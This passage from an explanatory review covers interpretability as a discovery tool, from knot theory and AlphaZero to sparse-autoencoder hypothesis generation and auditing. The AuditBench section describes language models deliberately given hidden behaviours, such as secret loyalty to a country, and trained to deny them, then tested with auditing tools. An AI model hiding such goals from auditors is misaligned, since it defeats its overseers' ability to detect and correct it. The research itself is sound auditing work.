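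Ranking the measurements by their correlation with the signature would probably have missed λ and b, which the formula needs. Reflecting a knot in a mirror reverses the signs of the signature and of a but leaves λ and b unchanged, so neither λ nor b correlates with the signature in a dataset that contains as many mirror images as originals.

Davis accepts that the network contributed more to the other result in the *Nature* paper. That result concerns Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, each of which is defined for a pair of permutations (ways of ordering a list). According to a 40-year-old conjecture, the polynomial can be calculated from an unlabelled graph of the permutations between the two in the pair. These graphs can have more than 360,000 nodes, so it is hard to develop an intuition for them by looking at them.

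Davies, Veličković and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomials from the graphs, then used gradients to find the most important part of each graph. Links that swap the first or last item of the list with another were more common in these parts than the mathematicians had anticipated, although the network had received no labels for the links. This pattern led them to a way of splitting each graph in two, and they proved that at least one such split always gives the right polynomial. They conjectured that every such split does, which would settle the old conjecture, and found no exception among about three million graphs.

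### Proofs that nobody has explained

AI systems now also prove major theorems directly. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 by working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Several independent programs confirmed it within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

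The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has no readable version. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

Someone who only wants to know whether a given statement is true now has less reason to train a network on examples and study it. But the mathematicians in the knot project suspected only that the geometry and the signature were related, and attribution helped them work out what to prove. Attribution is still useful for this, and becomes more so if AI systems can quickly prove or refute each guess. Studying explanations may still be overtaken if the same systems also become better at proposing guesses. Another advantage of studying explanations is that the resulting knot theorem fits on one line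 and uses a quantity people can picture.

### Directions in AlphaZero's activity

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) showed that many human chess concepts can be read from its network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that humans don't have.

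AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, while its network evaluates the positions along the way. The researchers represented a concept as a direction v in the activity of one network layer. They compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with one it rejected, and required the preferred one to score at least as high along v at every step t:

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the layer's activity in the preferred and rejected continuations. For example, if the activity is (3, 1, 0) in the preferred continuation and (1, 1, 2) in the rejected one, the direction (1, 0, 0) satisfies the inequality because its dot products with them are 3 and 1. The direction (0, 0, −1) also satisfies it, with dot products of 0 and −2. To narrow the choice, the researchers added more rejected continuations and looked for directions with few non-zero entries. They reversed the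 inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

They looked for these directions in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, then applied two filters:

- **Teachable.** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in a concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
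- **New.** They checked whether patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct the direction more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

As a control for the first filter, some early versions of AlphaZero were trained on random positions from its games. They improved less on a concept than versions trained on that concept's examples. They also improved less on random positions, so the concept's examples may have been better chess lessons in general. The second filter shows only that a direction fits AlphaZero's games better than the human games in the sample, so a grandmaster might still know the idea but rarely get to use it.

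### Puzzles for four grandmasters

The researchers showed the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first solved puzzles from three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
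|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, or about seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error is too small for these counts. The usual formula gives at least 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This still suggests an improvement, but much less strongly.

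The grandmaster study also lacked a control like the one for the early versions of AlphaZero. No grandmasters studied random AlphaZero positions instead, or solved both sets of puzzles without studying. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two tests at random, but with about four per concept in each test, one set could easily have been harder. They also acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for more surprising moves. They consider this less likely for players who routinely do so anyway, but a player who has just missed all 12 puzzles has a good reason to try a different approach.

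The researchers could have improved the design without adding players by also testing each grandmaster on the others' puzzles, since each had studied different concepts. If a player improved just as much on concepts they had not studied, the gain would have come from a general change in approach or from easier puzzles.

### Whether the description is right

The scores can't show whether the researchers described the concepts correctly, because the players never saw a description. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to attack a square, provokes a pawn move that weakens the black king, and then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it straight away. The weakness later makes a queen sacrifice possible. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using the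 opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common.

The player who studied this concept improved from none out of four to two out of four. That improvement could occur whether the direction represented one idea, two unrelated ideas, or something people have no word for. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found that human concepts matched the early layers of another strong chess network with up to 85% accuracy, but the deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. Schut and colleagues took their concepts from late layers of AlphaZero, which human concepts may match just as poorly.

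Chess programs can check whether a particular move is good by playing on from it, but a description of a concept needs a different test. The researchers could give the description to strong players who have seen none of the examples, and ask them to pick out the positions that show the concept from a mixture of equally difficult ones. If the players did no better than chance, the description would be wrong or too vague to use.

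The first knot conjecture was precise enough for a family of braids to refute it, and the refutation led to the theorem. The statement that AlphaZero uses its opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals is too imprecise for any chess position to refute.

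## Explanations of language models and text collections

A hypothesis about text can be stated precisely enough to be proved wrong. If someone suggests that headlines that mention being surprised or shocked get more clicks, anyone can compare the clicks on new headlines that do and don't. Researchers now get such hypotheses from the internal features of language models, which they extract with sparse autoencoders like the one Goodfire used to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease in blood. In much of this work, the researchers want to learn about the texts rather than the model, and they use the features as a long list of things a text might contain.

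### From headlines to hypotheses

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start with a collection of texts and an outcome for each, such as whether a headline got more clicks than its rival. Their method has three steps:

1. **Encode.** A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises its content. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the embedding as a few active features out of roughly a thousand.
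2. **Select.** A regression predicts the outcome from the features, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The researchers adjust the penalty until the number of features they want is left, usually 20.
3. **Name.** GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, compares texts that activate a feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and proposes a concept that only the first group contains. It does this three times, and a smaller model checks which name best predicts the feature on other texts.

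Each name is a hypothesis about the outcome. The researchers measure its strength by a separation score:

S = | average outcome with the concept − average outcome without it |

A feature may predict the outcome well while its name does not, because the name fits the feature poorly. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for outcomes between 0 and 1:

| S(name) − S(feature) | ≤ (1 − m) / q

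Here m measures how well the name fits. It is the smaller of two shares: how often the feature is active when the concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the feature is active. The number q is close to 1 for rare concepts. If m is 0.9 and q is 0.95, the name loses at most 0.11. But most of the concepts that predicted clicks had separation scores between 0.09 and 0.16, so even a fairly good name could lose the whole effect and stay within the limit. The evidence therefore has to come from testing the names on new texts.

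### Results on held-out texts

For that test, a language model read held-out texts and marked which of the 20 concepts each contained. This step did not use the autoencoder, so a badly named feature could not pass just because the feature itself was predictive. The researchers then put all 20 concepts into one regression and counted those that still predicted the outcome after correcting for 20 tests.

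They compared their method with three others. BERTopic sorts texts into topics. NLParam trains a network to predict the outcome and asks a language model to name its neurons. HypoGeniC gives labelled examples to a language model and asks it for hypotheses directly. The table gives the number of significant hypotheses out of 20, followed by how well all 20 together predicted the outcome.

| Method | Clicks on headlines (AUC) | Stars in restaurant reviews (R²) | Party of speakers in Congress (AUC) |
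|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) |

HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better than the autoencoder did, but partly by using hypotheses that nearly restate the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". The autoencoder's hypotheses were more specific, for example that a review mentions food poisoning or rude staff.

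For the speeches, the method took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, compared with $69.92 for NLParam and $11.02 for HypoGeniC. The latter two methods make a language model read every training text, so the researchers gave them only 20,000 of the 114,000 speeches. Current language models can read far more text at once than the ones in this comparison, so the cost gap may be smaller today.

The method also added to earlier findings from the same data. A well-known analysis of the speeches had listed 300 phrases typical of either party. Counts of these phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61, which rose to 0.74 when 33 hypotheses from the new method were added. The new hypotheses are also easier to interpret. The old list links the phrase "oil companies" to Democrats without showing what they said about them, while the corresponding hypothesis is that the speaker criticises oil companies.

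The headlines come from a website that randomly showed each visitor one of two headlines for the same article, so any real difference in clicks was caused by the wording of the headline. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, so the data don't show that surprise itself attracts readers. To test that, an editor could write pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention surprise.

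### Confounders and thousands of tests

Another problem with the speeches is that members of Congress talk about the places they represent. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) point out that mentions of national parks predict a speaker's party because public land is unevenly distributed across the states, even though parks are not a partisan issue.

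Suppose that Republicans give 80% of western speeches and 40% of eastern speeches. Suppose also that 40% of western speeches and 5% of eastern speeches mention parks, regardless of the speaker's party. With equal numbers of speeches from both regions, Republicans give 76% of the speeches that mention parks and 55% of the others. A method that ignores region would report a difference of about 20 percentage points.

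Xu and colleagues change only the selection step. They subtract from each feature and each outcome its average within the same region, or within another group the researcher specifies. This removes the difference between the parties in the example. They also give small groups more weight so that large ones don't dominate the results. In a test where the relevant topics were rare in one of two collections, this method's hypotheses scored 0.73 for similarity to the known answers, on a scale where 0.5 means related and 1 means the same. The original selection scored 0.39, and language models that read samples of the texts directly scored below 0.1.

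Subtracting averages fails if a difference changes direction between groups, for example if one party talks more about a topic before 2011 and the other party does afterwards. For this case, Xu and colleagues offer another version that gives each feature a separate effect in each group. This version was the only method that found such reversals, but it did no better than the original selection when the relevant topics were rare. Neither version can correct for a confounder that the researcher hasn't thought of.

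A larger set of concepts makes it easier to discover something unexpected but also produces more chance findings. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025, revised November 2026) tests all the concepts at once and names only those that pass. With 10,000 concepts, a simple correction that keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5% would require a p-value below 0.000005 for each concept, which a study with a few hundred texts will rarely reach. Carlson instead limits the chance of k or more false findings, with k chosen by the researcher.

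For k = 5, the threshold can be at least five times looser. A threshold of 0.000025 per concept gives an expected 0.25 false findings, so the probability of five or more is at most 5%. Carlson's procedure gains further power by using resampled data to account for concepts that tend to occur together. It reproduced some of the findings of three recent economics studies, refined others and produced new ones.

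The guarantee covers the features but not their names. A test can establish that an experiment made feature 2 more common in people's answers, but a language model then has to work out that feature 2 means "mentions of politics". Carlson therefore scores each name separately on texts held back for this.

### Differences between chatbots

Researchers can use the same approach to compare what different chatbots write. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit first released in December 2025, passes every text through one language model, Llama 3.3 70B. A ready-made autoencoder with 65,536 features records which features activate anywhere in the text. Because Llama only processes the texts, they can come from any chatbot, including one whose inner workings are secret.

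To find what distinguishes one chatbot, the researchers compare how often each feature appears in its answers and in other chatbots' answers to the same prompts. One language model turns the largest differences into hypotheses, and another checks each hypothesis against the answers. Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models of the time, and invited further conversation 46 points more often. For example, when a riddle about eggs in a carton ended by asking about a basket, Grok-4 noted that the riddle had not mentioned a basket before.

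The researchers also used the toolkit to find trends across five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. Newer models mentioned trade-offs more often, and specific offers of follow-up help began with GPT-4.1. In role-play, the models increasingly treated objects as people. The researchers confirmed this last trend with 185 new role-play prompts, which is better evidence than a recount of the answers that first suggested it.

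For comparison, Jiang and colleagues asked language models to find differences by reading the answers directly. This cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average. The autoencoder was also more reliable at finding unusual combinations of concepts. The researchers hid ten texts with odd pairings, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder found the pairings, but whether a language model found them depended on the order of the texts.

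### A phrase that a model picked up from its training data

In the toolkit's best example, a pattern in the data led to a test of a model. Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu 3, an openly published chatbot, for features of prompts that tended to occur with particular features of answers. Mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt tended to occur with "hope" in the answer, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The developers had told the model that wrote these answers to use this format.

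The pattern did not show whether Tulu 3 had learned the habit, or what would trigger it. To find out, the researchers wrote new prompts that varied five features separately. Tulu 3 tended to produce the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, even in some programming tasks. An ordinary version of Tulu 3's base model never produced it. A developer who knew only about the mathematics examples would not have expected the phrase in answers about code.

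This kind of search can find only concepts for which the autoencoder has a feature. Jiang and colleagues had descriptions for 61,521 of the 65,536 features, and suggest that some are missing because the autoencoder's makers removed many features related to harmful content. That would be a serious gap for an auditor looking for harmful behaviour.

### What human raters reward

Developers train chatbots partly on human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find out what people preferred in seven collections of such choices.

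For each collection, a small autoencoder was trained on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers being compared. Its 32 features describe how the answers differ. The effect of each feature on an answer's chance of winning was then estimated with length held constant.

| Collection | Feature of an answer | Change in chance of winning, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
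| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises environmental sustainability | −34 |

About four features were active for each pair of answers, and they captured roughly two-thirds of what a network trained to predict people's choices could predict. In a sample of choices that people had explained in writing, at least one active feature matched the stated reason 60% of the time, compared with 33% for the same number of inactive features.

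The collections contradict each other. Raters in HH-RLHF preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests, while visitors to LMArena voted strongly against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers. Developers commonly mix the two, which trains models on conflicting signals.

The examples suggest that the sustainability result arose because sustainability had nothing to do with the prompts, rather than from hostility to environmentalism. Three-quarters of the raters in that collection described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers warn that a model could still learn to avoid the subject even where it is relevant.

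To test the consequences of the refusal pattern, the researchers took the 1,000 LMArena examples with the strongest values of the refusal feature, switched the winning and losing answers, and trained a model to predict preferences from the corrected data. The model's accuracy on a public test of whether such models prefer safe answers rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. Its scores on other subjects, such as mathematics, barely changed. This shows that the chosen examples matter, though a language model told to look for unsafe votes might have found many of the same ones. An earlier study that used language models without an autoencoder also found that many LMArena votes conflict with safety.

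### Known and unknown concepts

Other research has made sparse autoencoders look much less useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 tasks of detecting something in a text, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained classifiers on either a language model's raw internal activity or the autoencoder's features, and for each task they chose the method that did best on validation data. Including the autoencoder as an option alongside five standard methods slightly lowered the average test score. It didn't help when examples were scarce or mislabelled, and on texts that differed from the training data, classifiers trained on the autoencoder's features often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activity.

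Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such results don't count against using autoencoders for discovery. In a detection task, the researcher already knows the concept and can train a classifier for it. The autoencoder's features contain no more information than the raw activity they summarise, so using them is unlikely to improve the classifier. In a discovery task, the researcher needs a list of candidate concepts, which logistic regression on raw activity doesn't provide. Errors also do less harm in discovery, because a false hypothesis can be caught when someone checks it on new texts, whereas an unreliable feature makes a detector worse. All five authors also developed the headline method, so they have a stake in the argument.

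The distinction explains most but not all of the evidence. Peng and colleagues describe the negative studies as limited to acting on known concepts, such as detecting them or making a model write about them. But Kantamneni and colleagues also used autoencoders for two discovery tasks, looking for spurious correlations and for poor-quality data. The autoencoders seemed promising at first, but simple methods achieved similar results. This doesn't contradict the headline study, where the autoencoder beat its rivals, but it means each new use needs a comparison with simple methods.

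Readable features may also be useful for detecting a known concept if people need to check the detector's decisions. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built detectors for AI-written text that schools or journals could inspect. They named the features automatically, had a language model predict from each name how strongly different texts would activate the feature, and kept only features whose predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of at least 0.7. The table shows the AUC of several detectors.

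| Detector | Texts like the training data | New test texts | Texts from another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained for the task | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Readable features of that network | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| Readable features of the original language model, adapted to the texts | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| About 930 grammatical and stylistic features | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |

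The trained network's readable features had the same weakness on new texts as the network itself. The detector in the third row did better on those texts, but it is a new detector and doesn't explain the old one. The main comparison also omits logistic regression on the original model's raw activity, the method that did so well for Kantamneni and colleagues. The improvement may therefore come from leaving the language model unchanged rather than from the autoencoder.

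### Searching for hidden behaviour

A language model may have habits that its developers don't know about, and finding them is a harder discovery task. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted such habits to compare auditing tools. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess to its behaviour, using one of two methods, which gave 56 models in all.

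The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in each condition it received one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. It audited every model 16 times with each tool.

| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Text continuation outside the chat format, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
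| Making the model write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The first three tools without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the inside of the model. Tools that use its internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the easiest group, models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from demonstrations. Sparse autoencoders added little for any group.

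This is evidence against the claim that autoencoders are good at finding unknown concepts, although the result may be partly due to how the auditor received the features. In the headline study, the outcomes showed which 20 features were worth naming. Here, the auditor got the features that were most active on 50 general prompts, with no indication of which were unusual. A secret loyalty might not come up in any of those prompts. An auditor could instead compare answers from the altered model and the original Llama, looking for features that are more common in one set, as Jiang and colleagues did with chatbots.

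Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the auditor. Sometimes the auditor hardly used the tool, couldn't separate the useful output from the noise, or saw relevant evidence but drew no conclusion from it. A more capable auditor might make better use of the internal tools.

The success rates don't measure false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and one correct guess out of ten counted as a success. When GPT-6 Astra audited models of stroke patients, it found nearly all the planted flaws but also reported problems in most of the unaltered models. Running the same auditor on an unaltered Llama would show whether it also reports secret loyalties when none were planted.

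The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the model had learned the behaviour from documents. The tool's advantage largely disappeared when the model had learned it from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing. A behaviour that emerges by accident in ordinary training might resemble either kind of planted behaviour or neither.

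### Explaining an alert about an employee

After an audit identifies some features, the next step is to check whether the model relies on them. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) examines this for language models that monitor employees. The models learn from logs of normal workdays and flag days they predict poorly, since those days may involve misuse such as stealing files. The logs came from a simulated company, so Angdembay knew which days involved misuse.

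The alerts partly reflected who the employee was, because the score covered both the day's activities and a profile of the person. This score ranked an insider's days of misuse above the same person's normal days with an average AUC of 0.68. Counting only the activities raised the average AUC to 0.85.

To explain the alerts, Angdembay used a sparse autoencoder and picked the five features that were most active on days of misuse relative to other employees' days. In an exploratory analysis of a second set of logs, changing the comparison group replaced many of the selected features. The original five were active on only 14 of 73 new days of misuse, and those 14 days came from two people.

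Angdembay then removed the selected features inside the model. This made its predictions of employees' activities slightly worse, so the model was using the features. But relative to a control edit that changed other features, the removal had a smaller effect on days of misuse than on similar normal days. The features therefore helped the model predict workdays in general, and it would have been wrong to call them signs of insider behaviour.

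The choice of control can decide the result of such a test. A good control leaves the selected features intact but otherwise changes the model's activity in a way as similar as possible to the removal, and there are several reasonable ways to measure similarity. Angdembay calculated how far one must move from one standard measure towards another before the estimated effect of the features disappears. In 33 of 34 runs on seven language models, moving at most 18% of the way was enough. Two careful auditors could therefore remove the same features from the same model and disagree about whether the features matter, unless they had agreed on the control beforehand.
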